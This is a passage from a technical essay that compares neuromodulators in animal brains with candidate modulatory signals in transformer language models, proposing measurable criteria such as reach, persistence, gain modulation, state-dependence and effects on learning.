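where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector and θ is a threshold. With θ = 0.1, the difference between the two updates has to be more than a tenth as long as the original update.

The threshold must be above zero. Almost everything in a transformer affects later computation, so every word would count as a broadcast if the slightest change were enough. Suppose a signal enters the residual stream just before layer 20 at position 500. Layers 20 to 40 can respond to it there and, through attention, at the 500 later positions. That makes 21 × 501 = 10,521 sites, or 26% of the total. An ordinary word at the start of a text can influence all 40,000 sites.

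As a control, the researcher swaps one ordinary word for another, measures the reach of that swap with the same threshold, and checks whether the signal's reach is clearly larger. The signal's knock-on effects should count, but only if they go beyond those of an ordinary message.

Knock-on effects may matter in the brain too. Pacholko, Wotton and Bekar (2020), in *Astrocytes*, point out that diffusion seems too limited to explain how neuromodulators change the state of the whole brain so quickly. They propose that astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that each surround more than 140,000 synapses, detect these chemicals and extend their effects. If this hypothesis is right, much of a neuromodulator's reach is indirect.

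Widespread effects alone do not show that there is one common signal, because a thousand unrelated messages could change the processing at a thousand positions. To test for a common signal, the researcher has to vary a single quantity, such as the strength of one vector, and see whether processing at the different sites changes with it, even if the direction of change differs between sites.

We can't derive an exact threshold for reach from the brain. A reasonable rule is that a signal passes if it affects a large share of both layers and positions, far more than the control, an ordinary word, does. It gets a partial score if it reaches further than the control but affects only a few layers or a short stretch of text, and it fails if it reaches no further than the control.

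### Measuring persistence

Persistence is a ratio of two durations:

persistence ratio = time constant of the signal / time constant of the process it affects

A signal's time constant, τ, is the time it takes to fall to about 37% of its starting level when nothing renews it. For a process such as choosing a word, the equivalent is roughly how long the process takes. If a fast synaptic signal takes 1 millisecond, the decay times that Colangelo and colleagues used for acetylcholine are 241 and 609 times as long.

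A single chemical can have more than one persistence ratio. How long dopamine acts, for example, depends on what one measures. Its concentration beside a release site falls within milliseconds. In slices of mouse brain, the sensors that Bulumulla and colleagues used showed dopamine clearing with a time constant of about 8 seconds in the striatum and 20 seconds in the amygdala. Özçete and colleagues caution that existing detectors often average over too much space or time, so these figures may be too long for any single point. The response inside the receiving cell has its own duration. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which brief, concentrated bursts of dopamine, about 100 milliseconds long and less than 5 micrometres across, activated a fast pathway through the D2 receptor, while low background levels activated a slower pathway through the same receptor.

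The criterion measures duration by how long the target's processing stays altered after the signal's source stops. A test based on the speed of release would count against dopamine, a neuromodulator whose release can start quickly.

A language model works in steps, so a simple equation can describe a signal that fades:

m(t+1) = (1 − 1/τ) m(t) + input(t)

Here m(t) is the level of the signal at step t, τ is the time constant in steps, and the input is whatever raises or lowers the level at that step. If τ is 50, the signal keeps 98% of its level from one step to the next. If a single input raises it from 0 to 1, with no further input, the level is 0.82 after 10 steps, 0.36 after 50 and 0.13 after 100. A steady input of 0.02 per step would hold it at 1 by replacing the 2% it loses. If τ is 1, the signal vanishes at the next step unless something renews it. The level can rise instantly whatever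 the value of τ, because τ governs only how long the level lasts.

Suppose each step is one token. If the signal affects the choice of the next token, its persistence ratio is 50, so it clearly outlasts that choice. If it affects the planning of a 25-token sentence, the ratio is 2, and it outlasts the sentence by much less. For a 500-token answer, the ratio is 0.1, so the signal ends long before the answer does.

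To estimate τ, a researcher can turn the signal on for a while in one run, leave it off in another, and then feed both runs the same further text. The token-by-token difference between their updates shows how fast the effect fades. The text has to be the same because a model reads its own output, so one word changed by the signal could change everything after it and make the effect seem to last far longer than the signal did. The runs will still differ in their key-value caches, which hold entries from when the signal was on. An effect can actually persist through these entries, but the cache also preserves ordinary messages, such as a name from the first line of a long document, so lasting a long time does not make something a modulator. Prompts, injected directions and a model's representations of emotion need to be timed separately because they reach later tokens by different routes.

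### Which clock?

The time constant in the example was 50 tokens, but a language model has other kinds of step. The table shows the same signal measured in those steps, assuming a model with 40 layers and a conversation with turns (messages) of 300 tokens each.

| Clock | One step | Time constant of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | One layer's updates | 2,000 steps |
| Tokens | One forward pass | 50 steps |
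| Turns | One message | 0.17 steps |
| Training steps | One change to the weights | Does not apply to a finished model |

Counting layers is too lenient a way to judge whether a signal lasts long enough. Most information in the residual stream carries over from one layer to the next, so nearly all of it would count as persistent, including the identity of the current word.

Tokens are a suitable unit of time for most questions about a model in use. An effect that continues over many tokens outlasts a single forward pass, the model's basic computation, much as acetylcholine's effect outlasts a fast synaptic signal.

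Turns are a better unit for states that might affect a whole conversation. Neuromodulation in the brain can also change over comparably long periods. Breton-Provencher and colleagues note in their review that noradrenaline neurons in the locus coeruleus are most active when an animal is awake, less active in non-REM sleep and silent in REM sleep. But one turn may contain five tokens and the next five thousand, so a result given in turns should also include the number of tokens.

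Training steps are the right clock when the process in question is learning, as it is for a learning-rate schedule.

Researchers should base the timescale for judging a signal's persistence on the process the signal supposedly affects, and choose it before they measure anything. Otherwise they could call a 50-token signal very persistent or hardly persistent at all, depending on the conclusion they wanted.

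### Constant settings and slow variables

The persistence criterion requires a signal that changes slowly, so a setting that never changes fails it, even though its infinite time constant seems to give it the best possible persistence ratio. If an infinite time constant were enough, all 8 billion weights of Llama 3.1 8B would pass too.

In the equation, a constant has no decay and no input, so m(t+1) = m(t). A slow variable's present level reflects its inputs over the past several steps, and it fades without new input. If the inputs to the 50-token signal arrive at random, its levels 10 tokens apart will have a correlation of about 0.82, whereas this correlation is undefined for a constant because its level never varies.

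The experiments on the crab's stomach show why constant settings are still worth studying. Adding the peptide proctolin to the dish showed what its presence does to the rhythm, but not how its level rises and falls in a living crab. A constant setting in a language model can likewise show what a given level does. It deserves a partial score for persistence because it outlasts each forward pass but has no slow dynamics of its own. If a person adjusts it from time to time, that person determines when it changes.

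A researcher can also mistake a fast signal for a constant one, as may have happened with the steady 2 nanomolar of dopamine. A signal's average over each turn could stay nearly the same even if the signal fluctuates from one token to the next. Recording it at every token would show these fluctuations.

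## What separates modulating a computation from driving it?

A signal can reach every layer of a language model, last for hundreds of tokens and still be an ordinary message, such as the name of the person a text is about. The modulation criterion, which any analogue must pass, excludes such messages. To apply it, we need a way to tell driving inputs from modulatory ones. Neuroscientists have worked on that problem mostly in the thalamus, which passes signals from most of the senses to the cortex.

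### Drivers and modulators in the thalamus

The lateral geniculate nucleus, a part of the thalamus, relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex. Each of its cells responds to light in a small region of the visual field, called the cell's receptive field. Bickford (2016), in *Thalamic Circuit Diversity*, reports that retinal axons supply only 5 to 10% of the synapses in this nucleus. Yet each cell has nearly the same receptive field as the few retinal cells that connect to it.

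In 1998 the neuroscientists Murray Sherman and Ray Guillery proposed calling the retinal inputs to geniculate cells "drivers", because they determine what the cells respond to. They called the other inputs "modulators", because these alter how well the retinal signal gets through. The modulators include feedback from the visual cortex and axons from the brainstem that release acetylcholine. Stimulating the brainstem source makes geniculate cells respond more strongly to the retina but hardly changes their receptive fields.

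Sherman and Guillery also listed physical features that identify a driver. *Motor thalamus integration of cortical, cerebellar and basal ganglia information* (Bosch-Bouju, Hyland and Parr-Brownlie, 2013) sets out their criteria, and the table combines these with the typical features of cortical feedback, a modulator.

| Feature | Driver | Cortical feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Axon | Thick, with dense branches | Thin |
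| Position on the receiving cell | Near the cell body | Far out on the cell's branches |
| Side branch to the reticular nucleus, which inhibits the thalamus | No | Yes |
| Transmitter | Glutamate | Glutamate |
| Receptors | Ion channels | Ion channels and G protein-coupled receptors |
| Response to one spike | Large enough to trigger a spike reliably | Small |
| Response to rapid repeated spikes | Shrinks | Grows |

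An input that misses any of the driver criteria counts as a modulator by default, which produces some odd results. Axons from the basal ganglia to the movement-related part of the thalamus release GABA, so they cannot count as drivers. But some of them have giant endings near the cell body, each with 5 to 20 points of contact, and Bosch-Bouju and colleagues argue that these inputs control the receiving cells much as drivers do. Bickford describes another awkward case, from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. Many of its axons can converge on one thalamic cell, and in cats the cells in the receiving region have much larger receptive fields than cells in the part of the colliculus used for comparison. Here the combination of inputs may determine what a cell responds to.

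Even for glutamate, anatomy alone isn't enough to tell drivers from modulators. According to *Convergence of inputs from the basal ganglia with layer 5*, modulator synapses are always fairly small, but driver synapses can be small or large.

Most of these criteria describe how a synapse makes transmission reliable, and nothing in a language model corresponds to them. The role they were meant to detect, determining what the receiving unit responds to, still applies to language models.

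### Taking the drive away

One test for a modulatory role is to remove the driving input and see whether the other input still has any effect. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) reviews experiments that suppressed feedback to visual areas, for example by cooling the cortex that sends it. Losing the feedback changed how neurons responded to their driving input, but it did not affect their background activity or fundamentally change what they responded to.

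Adams, Shipp and Friston call the resulting definition "somewhat circular" because it defines a modulator as whatever needs a driver, and a driver as whatever a modulator needs. We can avoid this circularity in the geniculate nucleus, where receptive fields match those of the retina, so we can identify the retina as the driver without removing any inputs.

In some brain-imaging studies, feedback seemed to sustain or even start activity in the primary visual cortex without any signal from the retina. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* adds evidence from individual synapses that feedback can drive and that signals coming forward from the senses can modulate. We therefore can't tell from a pathway's direction whether it drives or modulates. Similarly, we shouldn't assume that the user's text always drives a language model and that everything else modulates it.

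### A formal definition

In *The coherent organization of mental life depends on mechanisms for context-sensitive gain-control*, Phillips and Silverstein (2013) distinguish driving inputs, which are both necessary and sufficient for an output signal, from contextual inputs, which are neither.

Kay and Phillips (2018), in *Contrasting information theoretic decompositions of modulatory and arithmetic interactions*, illustrate this with an ambiguous shape that could be a B or a 13. People tend to see a B when the shape stands between A and C, and a 13 when it stands between 12 and 14. Without any neighbours, they still see that something is there. With the neighbours but no shape, they see neither a B nor a 13. Kay and Phillips call this kind of influence contextual modulation and give it four conditions:

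1. The drive is sufficient for the output to carry information about the drive, so context is not necessary.
2. The drive is necessary for this, so context is not sufficient.
3. The output can carry information unique to the drive, but not information unique to the context.
4. Context can strengthen the transmission of information about the drive when the drive is weak.

To check these conditions, they used partial information decomposition. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much someone learns about an output by knowing the inputs. The decomposition splits it into four parts:

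I(Y; R, C) = Unq(R) + Unq(C) + Shd + Syn

Here Y is the output, R the drive and C the context. Unq(R) and Unq(C) are the information about Y that only the drive or only the context provides. Shd is shared information, which either input would provide, and Syn is synergy, which is available only from both together. Suppose R and C are two coin tosses. If the output copies R, Unq(R) is 1 bit. If the output is 1 when the coins match and 0 when they don't, neither coin alone helps predict it, but the two together determine it, so Syn is 1 bit.

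Kay and Phillips simulated a unit whose output is either 1 or −1. The probability of a 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−T(r, c)))

where r and c are the values of the drive and the context, and T is the transfer function, the rule that combines them. They tried eight rules. The one that best fitted their conditions was

T(r, c) = ½ r (1 + exp(rc))

If the context c is 0, the result equals the drive r. If r is 0, the result is 0 whatever the context. With a drive of 1, a context of 1 raises the result to 1.86, and a context of −1 lowers it to 0.68. Opposing context can never reduce the result below half the drive, so it cannot reverse the drive's sign.

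For each rule, they drew a million pairs of inputs at each of four combinations of strength. The table shows what the output mainly carried information about.

| Rule | Context near zero | Drive near zero | Weak drive, moderate context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, r + c | The drive | The context | The context |
| Multiplication, rc | Very little | Very little | Synergy |
| Modulation, ½ r (1 + exp(rc)) | The drive | Nothing | The drive, more than without context |

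Addition and multiplication both treat their two inputs alike. The stronger input dominates in addition, while the output of multiplication mostly depends on how the inputs relate to each other. Only the modulatory rules give the drive and the context different roles. In the last column, context raised the output's information about a weak drive by 0.4 bits, out of a possible 1 bit for a two-valued output. However, most of the increase was in shared information, and the drive and the context tended to agree in that run.

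Researchers have several competing ways to calculate the four parts. Kay and Phillips tried five methods, and three gave almost identical results. A fourth assigned some unique information to the context when neither input was near zero, which violates the third condition. The broad contrast with addition and multiplication held under all five.

### Adding and multiplying

The main difference is easier to see by comparing two simpler rules, y = x + m and y = (1 + m)x, where x is the driving input, m is the signal in question and y is the output.

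| Rule | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Either rule with m = 0 | 0 | 2 |
| y = x + m with m = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| y = (1 + m)x with m = 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

The added signal contributes 0.5 whatever the input, and at x = 0 it is the whole output. The multiplying signal contributes nothing at x = 0, 1 at x = 2, and would contribute 2 at x = 4.

Kay and Phillips tested (1 + m)x as one of four modulatory rules. At first it did poorly, producing mostly synergy when the drive was weak and the context moderate, as plain multiplication does. This happened because the context in that simulation was usually near 5 or −5, so the factor 1 + m was near 6 or −4, and a negative factor turns evidence for one output into evidence for the other. When they repeated the simulation with inputs that were almost always positive, the rule met all four conditions. It therefore counts as modulation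 only while 1 + m stays above zero.

Plain multiplication, y = mx, raises a different difficulty. If m is 0, y is 0 whatever the value of x, so m is as necessary as x. Kay and Phillips point out that defining a driver as a necessary input would therefore make m a driver, although neuroscientists usually call multiplication and division modulatory. They gave up their earlier view that divisive normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring cells divides a cell's response, is a form of contextual modulation. They also conclude that a change in the slope of a neuron's response is not enough to show contextual modulation.

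The test of necessity is too strict for neuromodulators. The three-factor rule for learning also just multiplies its factors, so dopamine would count as driving learning under this test, even though it doesn't determine which connections change.

A plain product can count as modulation when one common factor multiplies many different inputs. Suppose a factor m multiplies the inputs to two units, 3 and 1. If m is 2, the outputs are 6 and 2, still in a ratio of three to one. The inputs determine the pattern, and m determines only its overall size. Adding 2 to both inputs instead gives 5 and 3, which is a different pattern. With a single unit, the arithmetic alone doesn't show which factor is the driver and which is the modulator.

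### When an addition changes the gain

An addition can modulate a computation as well as drive it, depending on what happens to the sum afterwards.

The same signal can modulate a unit or drive it, depending on the signal's strength. For example, a unit might give no output until its input exceeds 3, and then give the excess. Inputs of 0, 2 and 3 all produce 0. With a constant signal of 2 added to the input, 0 still produces 0, but 2 produces 1 and 3 produces 2. For inputs between 2 and 3, the signal has raised the unit's gain from 0 to 1. It produces no output on its own, as a modulator should. If the signal rises to 5, however, the unit gives an output of 2 with no other input, so the signal is now driving it.

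Real modulators both add to their target and change how it responds to other input. In *Metabotropic Glutamatergic Signaling Adaptively Controls Trans-thalamic Communication*, Lai and Wang (2026) modelled G protein-coupled receptors for glutamate that close some of the channels through which potassium leaks out of a cell. This adds to the cell's voltage for several seconds and lets voltage changes travel further along its branches. Together, these effects increased the gain of a simulated neuron from the visual cortex. In simulated thalamic cells, the lasting rise in voltage changed the firing pattern from bursts to single spikes. Recordings from mice supported this prediction, since bursts became rarer as the experimenters repeatedly stimulated the cortical feedback. A rule that a modulator must add nothing to its target would exclude these receptors.

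A contextual input can also take over as the driver when the usual drive is weak. Kay, Schulz and Phillips (2022), in *A Comparison of Partial Information Decompositions*, studied large cortical neurons that receive one set of inputs near the cell body and another, carrying contextual signals, on distant branches. In data from a detailed computer model of such a cell, three of five decomposition methods suggested that the distant inputs drove the cell when the near ones were weak, and that the near ones took over as they grew stronger. The other two methods gave more mixed results. All five must agree on the difference between the two inputs' unique information, because it equals the difference between their ordinary mutual information with the output.

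In a transformer, adding a signal can change the gain on other signals through normalisation. Llama 3.1 8B, like most current models, rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard size before each attention and feedforward step. Suppose the vector is (3, 4, 0) and the standard length is 1. The vector's length is 5, so the next step receives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If something adds 12 to the third entry, the length becomes 13 and the next step receives about (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The addition has shrunk the first two entries to 38% of their former size, as if it had divided them, though the new third entry may also carry content of its own. Doubling the original vector to (6, 8, 0) doesn't change what the next step receives, because rescaling cancels it. Whether a signal is added or multiplied where it enters a model is therefore a poor guide to whether it drives or modulates the computation.

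### One number that switches behaviour

A common factor can do more than strengthen or weaken a response. In *Neuromodulators generate multiple context-relevant behaviors in a recurrent neural network*, Tsuda, Pate and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back to one another, on a task with two stimuli. The networks had to respond one way with their normal weights and another way when a single factor halved all of them. For example, one stimulus called for an output of 1 with the normal weights and 0 with the halved weights. All ten networks in the main experiment learned both behaviours with one set of weights.

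The factor worked even when it scaled the weights for only 10% of the units. A network with nine separate groups of units, each under its own factor, learned nine behaviours. Intermediate levels of the factor, which were not used in training, produced intermediate outputs. The relation between factor and output was nonlinear and varied between networks. Among 29 networks trained with a factor of 9, the level that produced half the full effect ranged from 2.1 to 6.5.

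Tsuda and colleagues also tried adding a constant current to the units the factor normally affected. This could move the output towards the other behaviour too, but the network's activity changed along a different path. A network's sensitivity to the factor did not predict its sensitivity to the current. Someone who saw only the final output could easily mistake one intervention for the other.

These networks learned to use the factor during training, so the experiment doesn't show that scaling an arbitrary network's weights would bring out useful behaviours. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* describes an experiment by Wainstein and colleagues that avoids this limitation. They trained a recurrent network to identify a picture as it gradually changed from a plane into a shark, and changed the gain of the network's units only after training. Higher gain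 made the network's answer switch earlier, and lower gain made it switch later.

Recurrence may matter to such results. In *Learned adaptive properties for mitigation of weight perturbations in embedded spiking networks*, a single global signal helped recurrent networks recover from disturbances to their weights but didn't help feedforward ones. A transformer has no recurrent loops within a forward pass, although each new token depends on the ones before it.

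The switching task also shows a weakness in the idea that a modulator never affects content. With only two stimuli and a few possible outputs, the factor determines as much about the output as the stimulus does. The crab's modulators can also select a rhythm, and Guarino and colleagues found "switching" as well as "scaling" in single neurons. A factor can select among ways of responding and still count as a modulator if the input supplies the detail. A language model can produce far more varied outputs than these small networks, so it is easier to see where the detail comes from.

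### Three tests for a language model

The empty-input test removes the input that normally drives the model. A researcher compares the model's output with the signal on and off, first on ordinary text and then on an empty message or neutral filler. Both runs in the second comparison must use the same text, because a language model has no silent state to serve as a baseline and assigns a probability to every token even when the message is empty. If the signal makes the model write about a particular topic, it has supplied content, which counts against calling it a modulator. A change in the length or variety of the text would count less against it. Proctolin likewise changes the rhythm of the crab's ganglion in a dish, where there is no food to respond to, because it acts on activity that the circuit produces by itself.

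The content test checks whether the signal alone determines what the output is about. The researcher asks questions on ten topics, equally often with the signal off and on, and records the topic of each answer. If every answer stays on the question's topic, the mutual information between question and answer is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the mutual information between signal and answer is 0. If turning on the signal instead makes every answer about crabs, which are not among the ten topics, the mutual information between signal and answer rises to 1 bit, the most an on-off signal can provide, and that between question and answer falls to about 1.7 bits.

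Both figures are necessary. A signal that swapped the topics in pairs, so that questions about tax got answers about gardening and vice versa, would still score 0, but the question's figure would drop to 2.3 bits. This is synergy, as with the factor that changed sign. None of these calculations depends on the choice of decomposition method, because the researcher pairs every question with both levels of the signal.

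The researcher also has to decide beforehand what counts as content. A signal that makes answers more formal would score 0 for topic and up to 1 bit for formality. The formality score doesn't disqualify it as a modulator, since the rhythm of a crab's ganglion also shows whether proctolin is present.

In the scaling test, the researcher varies the strength of the input. For example, the model could read restaurant reviews with between zero and five complaints and then choose between "good" and "bad". The researcher measures the logit of "bad" minus the logit of "good", with the signal off and on. The signal is adding if it raises this difference by the same amount for every review, and changing the gain if the increase grows with the number of complaints. When a line, y = a + bx, is fitted to each set of results, adding changes a and changing the gain changes b. A signal that switches the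 model to another way of responding may fit neither pattern, and then the content test matters more.

Using probabilities here instead of logits would make a constant addition look as though it depended on the input. If "good" and "bad" are the only candidates, adding 0.5 to the difference between their logits can raise the probability of "bad" from 0.50 to 0.62, but the same addition raises it only to 0.989 if it starts at 0.982.

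Each test needs several signal strengths, because the unit with a threshold of 3 passed the empty-input test at a strength of 2 and failed it at 5. A signal that modulates at the strengths a model normally uses should pass even if it drives the output at extreme strengths.

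## What must set the signal, and must it affect learning?

The peptide proctolin modulates the crab's stomach rhythm whether a neuron releases it or an experimenter adds it to the dish. The two cases differ in what sets the amount, which is what the state-dependence criterion is about. Some modulators also change what a circuit learns, as well as how it responds now, and the plasticity criterion is about this further effect.

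### Modulation from inside and outside a circuit

The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls food into its mouth with a toothed, tongue-like organ called the radula. Two motor neurons release acetylcholine to contract one of the muscles that close the radula, and they also release peptides. Another group of neurons, the metacerebral cells, modulates the same muscle with serotonin. *Peptide Cotransmitters as Dynamic, Intrinsic Modulators of Network Activity* (Cropper, Jing and colleagues, 2018) traces the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic modulation to a comparison of these two sources. The peptides are intrinsic modulators because they come from neurons that produce the feeding movements. The serotonin is extrinsic because activity in the metacerebral cells doesn't make the muscle contract, and a slug that has lost these cells still feeds.

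The amount of an intrinsic modulator released depends on what the circuit is doing. When experimenters made a motor neuron fire 12 times a second for 3.5 seconds out of every 7, it released little peptide at first. Release then rose to a peak and declined, although the firing pattern never changed. In other experiments, each spike released more peptide when the rests between bursts were shorter, so fast feeding should produce more modulation than slow feeding.

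This may help explain why a slug's bites improve with repetition. A neuron called CBI-2 starts feeding movements and also releases peptides. After its first burst, the motor neurons that open and close the radula are active at the same time. If CBI-2 repeats the burst every 30 seconds, the motor neurons settle into a clear sequence that pulls food in. Cropper and colleagues think that growing peptide release contributes to this "repetition priming", though the peptides' effects may also build up inside the receiving cells.

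The metacerebral cells are less closely tied to the feeding circuit, because their firing depends partly on a sensory neuron that doesn't drive feeding movements. Lizbinski and Dacks (2018), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Neuromodulation of Olfactory Processing*, describe intrinsic modulation as a "memory" of a network's own activity and extrinsic modulation as context from the rest of the animal. Intrinsic and extrinsic modulation can also combine. For example, the metacerebral cells make CBI-2 release more transmitter, which shortens the delay before a bite.

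Both kinds meet the state-dependence criterion if the system is the whole slug. With a language model, a researcher has to say where the system ends. Suppose a second program reads the model's activations and uses them to adjust a signal. The signal is extrinsic to the model, but it is state-dependent for a system that includes both the model and the second program.

### Release, effect, feedback and clearance

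Dopamine neurons regulate their own output. When they fire, they release dopamine, which acts on receptors on other cells and on D2 receptors on the dopamine neurons themselves, called autoreceptors. According to *Current Review of the Function and Regulation of Tuberoinfundibular Dopamine Neurons*, autoreceptors reduce the cells' firing and their production and release of dopamine. A protein called the dopamine transporter also pumps dopamine back into the neurons, which repackage it for later use. *Intrinsic and synaptic regulation of axonal excitability in dopaminergic neurons* adds that autoreceptors may also respond directly to a cell's voltage, which would let them detect a burst of spikes before dopamine reaches them.

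The equation for a fading signal can include this loop:

m(t+1) = (1 − 1/τ) m(t) + s − k m(t)

Here s is the drive to release the signal, and k is the strength of the feedback. With τ at 50 steps and s at 0.02, as in the earlier example, the level settles at 1 without feedback and at 0.5 with k = 0.02. If a drug slows clearance so that τ rises to 200, the level rises from 1 to 4 without feedback, but only from 0.5 to 0.8 with it.

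Drugs that block the dopamine transporter slow clearance in this way. *Disruption of Dopamine Homeostasis by Psychostimulants* reports that blocking the transporter keeps dopamine in the synapse much longer, while blocking related transporters or the enzymes that break dopamine down does not change how fast it clears. The brain also needs the transporter to maintain its dopamine stores. Mice without it store less dopamine in their cells, even though an enzyme needed to make dopamine is nearly twice as active as normal.

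A transporter blocker distorts the dopamine signal, but the brain still releases dopamine according to its own state, so the resulting level gets a partial score for state-dependence. A drug that activates receptors directly, like the oxotremorine in the crab experiments, replaces the natural signal with a dose the experimenter chose, so it fails on state-dependence. An imposed signal can still affect learning. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* describes the discovery that drugs of abuse cause dopamine release and so, in a sense, drive learning in the form of addiction.

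A signal meets the criterion if the system's condition sets the signal's level in normal operation. The criterion does not require autoreceptors, transporters, or a loop that corrects the level afterwards.

### What counts as a model's internal state?

Neuromodulators reflect several conditions at once. Dopamine release depends partly on how an outcome compares with the animal's expectation. Mei, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks*, review evidence that dopamine neurons also respond to movement and threats. Models of noradrenaline and acetylcholine link both to uncertainty. Some of these conditions may have counterparts in a language model.

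Uncertainty is the easiest to calculate. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities measures it in bits:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

The earlier probabilities of 0.67 for "stomach", 0.24 for "claws" and 0.09 for "shell" have an entropy of about 1.2 bits, out of a possible 1.6 for three candidates. Entropy can be high because the model lacks an answer or because there are many ways to phrase the answer it has. Entropy also changes with every token, so a signal based on it would need some form of averaging to persist.

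Recent success could also set the signal. If a model that writes code has passed 80% of its recent tests, its expected score on the next one is 0.8. The difference between its actual and expected scores is +0.2 if it passes and −0.8 if it fails. This difference is much like the signal that dopamine bursts seem to carry. The system has to keep the record of recent results itself, either in the model's activations or in a program that runs alongside the model.

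Li and colleagues also suggest variables that track an energy budget. For a language model, the budget could be the number of tokens it may still produce. This counts as internal state if the system tracks the remaining budget and the signal changes as it runs down, but not if the budget is a fixed limit that nothing in the system monitors.

The broadest candidate is any pattern of activations that summarises the context, such as one that indicates that a conversation has become hostile. This could make the criterion too easy to meet, because every activation in a transformer depends on the text, including one that only represents the word "crab". To count as a state, a condition should be common to many subjects. A researcher can check this by comparing confident and uncertain answers on each of three subjects, such as tax, chess and cookery. The signal should follow the uncertainty in all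 three and change little when only the subject changes.

A model can have a condition of its own even though its activations all come from text that somebody else supplied. Animals' modulators also respond to outside events. For example, food in the slug's mouth activates CBI-2. The test is whether the system computes the signal's level from its input or someone sets the level directly. A user who writes a confusing question doesn't choose the resulting entropy the way a developer chooses a number in a settings file.

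Dependence on the network's state is weak evidence of neuromodulation by itself. Lizbinski and Dacks describe how local neurons in the fruit fly's smell system inhibit the incoming signal more strongly as total input rises, which keeps the output cells from reaching their maximum rate too soon. The rescaling step in a transformer also depends on the size of the network's own activity, but it calculates a separate scale at every site and then discards it, so the scale is neither broadcast nor persistent.

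### The three-factor rule

Many theories of learning in the brain begin with the idea that a connection changes when the neurons on both sides of it are active. This alone can't explain how an animal learns which actions pay off, because the neurons behind a useless action are active together too. In the three-factor rule, the modulator supplies the missing information. A simple version of the rule is

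Δw = η × pre × post × M(t)

Here η is a fixed learning rate, the product pre × post replaces the general function f(pre, post), and M(t) is the modulator's level at time t. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.40, η is 0.1, pre is 1 and post is 0.5.

| M | Change | New strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | +0.05 | 0.45 |
| −1 | −0.05 | 0.35 |

If a neighbouring connection's sending neuron is silent, its pre is 0, so the connection doesn't change, whatever the value of M. This is how a widespread signal can have specific effects on learning.

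A concentration can't be negative, so M usually stands for a departure from a baseline. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) shows that the same rule gives different kinds of learning depending on what M represents. M can be the reward minus the expected reward, or a measure of surprise. If M is a positive constant, the rule reduces to ordinary two-factor learning, which doesn't depend on a modulator.

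Rewards often arrive after the relevant neurons have stopped firing. Theorists therefore add an eligibility trace, a temporary mark that joint activity leaves at a synapse. The modulator multiplies whatever remains of the mark. If the mark starts at 0.05 and fades with a time constant of 1 second, a modulator level of 1 that arrives a second later changes the connection by only 0.018. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* estimates that the mark should last between 200 milliseconds and 2 seconds for simple actions. A baby who grasps a bottle on the third try would learn nothing from a much shorter mark, while a much longer one would strengthen the two failed attempts almost as much as the successful one. Experiments on the striatum roughly fit this estimate. *Signaling models for dopamine-dependent temporal contiguity in striatal synaptic plasticity* (Urakubo, Yagishita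 and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work in which dopamine enlarged the receiving side of a synapse only within a few seconds of paired activity.

### Dopamine between the cortex and the striatum

Reynolds, Avvisati and colleagues (2022), in *Coincidence of cholinergic pauses, dopaminergic activation and depolarisation of spiny projection neurons*, tested how dopamine changes the synapses through which the cortex excites neurons in the striatum. In anaesthetised rats, they stimulated dopamine neurons in the midbrain with one electrode and raised the voltage of a single striatal neuron with another. They timed both events either to coincide with a pause in the firing of nearby acetylcholine neurons or to miss it. Twenty minutes later, they compared the neuron's response to a test pulse in the cortex with its response beforehand.

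| Condition | Change in response |
|---|---|
| Dopamine and raised voltage together, during the pause | +17.2% |
| Dopamine and raised voltage together, outside the pause | −1.0% |
| Dopamine alone, during the pause | −14.0% |
| Raised voltage alone, during the pause | −15.8% |
| Raised voltage outside the pause, then dopamine during it | −2.7% |

Only the combination of all three events strengthened the synapses. Each condition had only five to seven animals, and the 17.2% increase had a standard error of 10.2 percentage points. However, a separate experiment supports the result. When flashes of light activated the dopamine neurons, lasting strengthening again occurred only when dopamine coincided with the pause.

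The results don't exactly fit a simple product. If a missing factor were zero, dopamine alone and raised voltage alone should have had no effect, but each weakened the synapses. Part of the explanation may be that M isn't zero without a burst, because background dopamine is still present. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* replaces M with a function of dopamine relative to its baseline, with a separate function for each of the two main types of striatal neuron. The acetylcholine pause is a further condition that the three-factor rule leaves out. Still, the experiment supports the rule's main idea, that a modulator can determine whether activity strengthens a synapse.

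### Modulators that reconfigure without teaching

Some modulators change a circuit's behaviour with no sign that it has learned anything. *A brain-gut excitatory peptide/CCHamide homolog regulates satiation and motivational state transitions* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a peptide that cells in the slug's gut and nervous system produce, probably as a signal that the animal has eaten enough. Injecting a suitable dose made slugs eat less. In isolated ganglia, stimulating the neuron CBI-2 normally produced the activity pattern for pulling food in. With the peptide present, a motor neuron that closes the radula became more active during the radula's outward phase and less active during its return phase, as it does when the slug pushes an object out. The outward phase also became shorter.

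The peptide reduced the excitability of two neurons that lengthen the outward phase and increased the excitability of one that promotes pushing objects out. When the experimenters washed the peptide away, the outward phase returned to its original length. The peptide changed how the circuit worked only temporarily, so a requirement that every neuromodulator affect learning would exclude it.

*Synaptic and intrinsic plasticity mediated by CCK-type signaling coordinates behavioral changes* reports that a related peptide alters both the excitability of neurons and the strength of synapses as a slug becomes full. Neuroscientists call both kinds of change "plasticity". But a synapse that is stronger only while the peptide is present doesn't store anything about the slug's experience, so that change would not meet the plasticity criterion, which requires an effect on learning.

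A signal that doesn't affect plasticity can therefore still count as a neuromodulator. It resembles the slug's satiation peptide more than it resembles dopamine in the striatum. But anyone who compares a signal to dopamine because of dopamine's role in reward needs evidence that the signal affects learning.

### Three kinds of learning in a language model

"Learning" can refer to three different processes in a language model, and only two of them change its weights.

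| Process | What changes | Best possible score on plasticity |
|---|---|---|
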